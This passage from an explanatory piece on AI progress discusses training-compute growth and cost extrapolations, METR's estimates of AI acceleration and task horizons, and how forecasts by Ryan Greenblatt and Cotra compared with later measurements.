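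In Merali's sample, training compute grew by a factor of 6.1 a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 8,000. If each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.6 trillion in five years. Companies could not sustain that growth in spending for long, so progress would have to rely increasingly on better algorithms and training methods.

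METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which makes this limit less certain. Progress could still slow if compute stopped growing, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI assistants that suggest more ideas may increase that need.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She raised her guess to over 100 hours in March, after METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had more than double the horizon of a model released two and a half months earlier.

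By November, the horizon was about 40 hours, at the upper end of her January range. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach about 52 hours by the end of December, only half her March figure. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, and comparing two such estimates could easily make growth look faster than it was.
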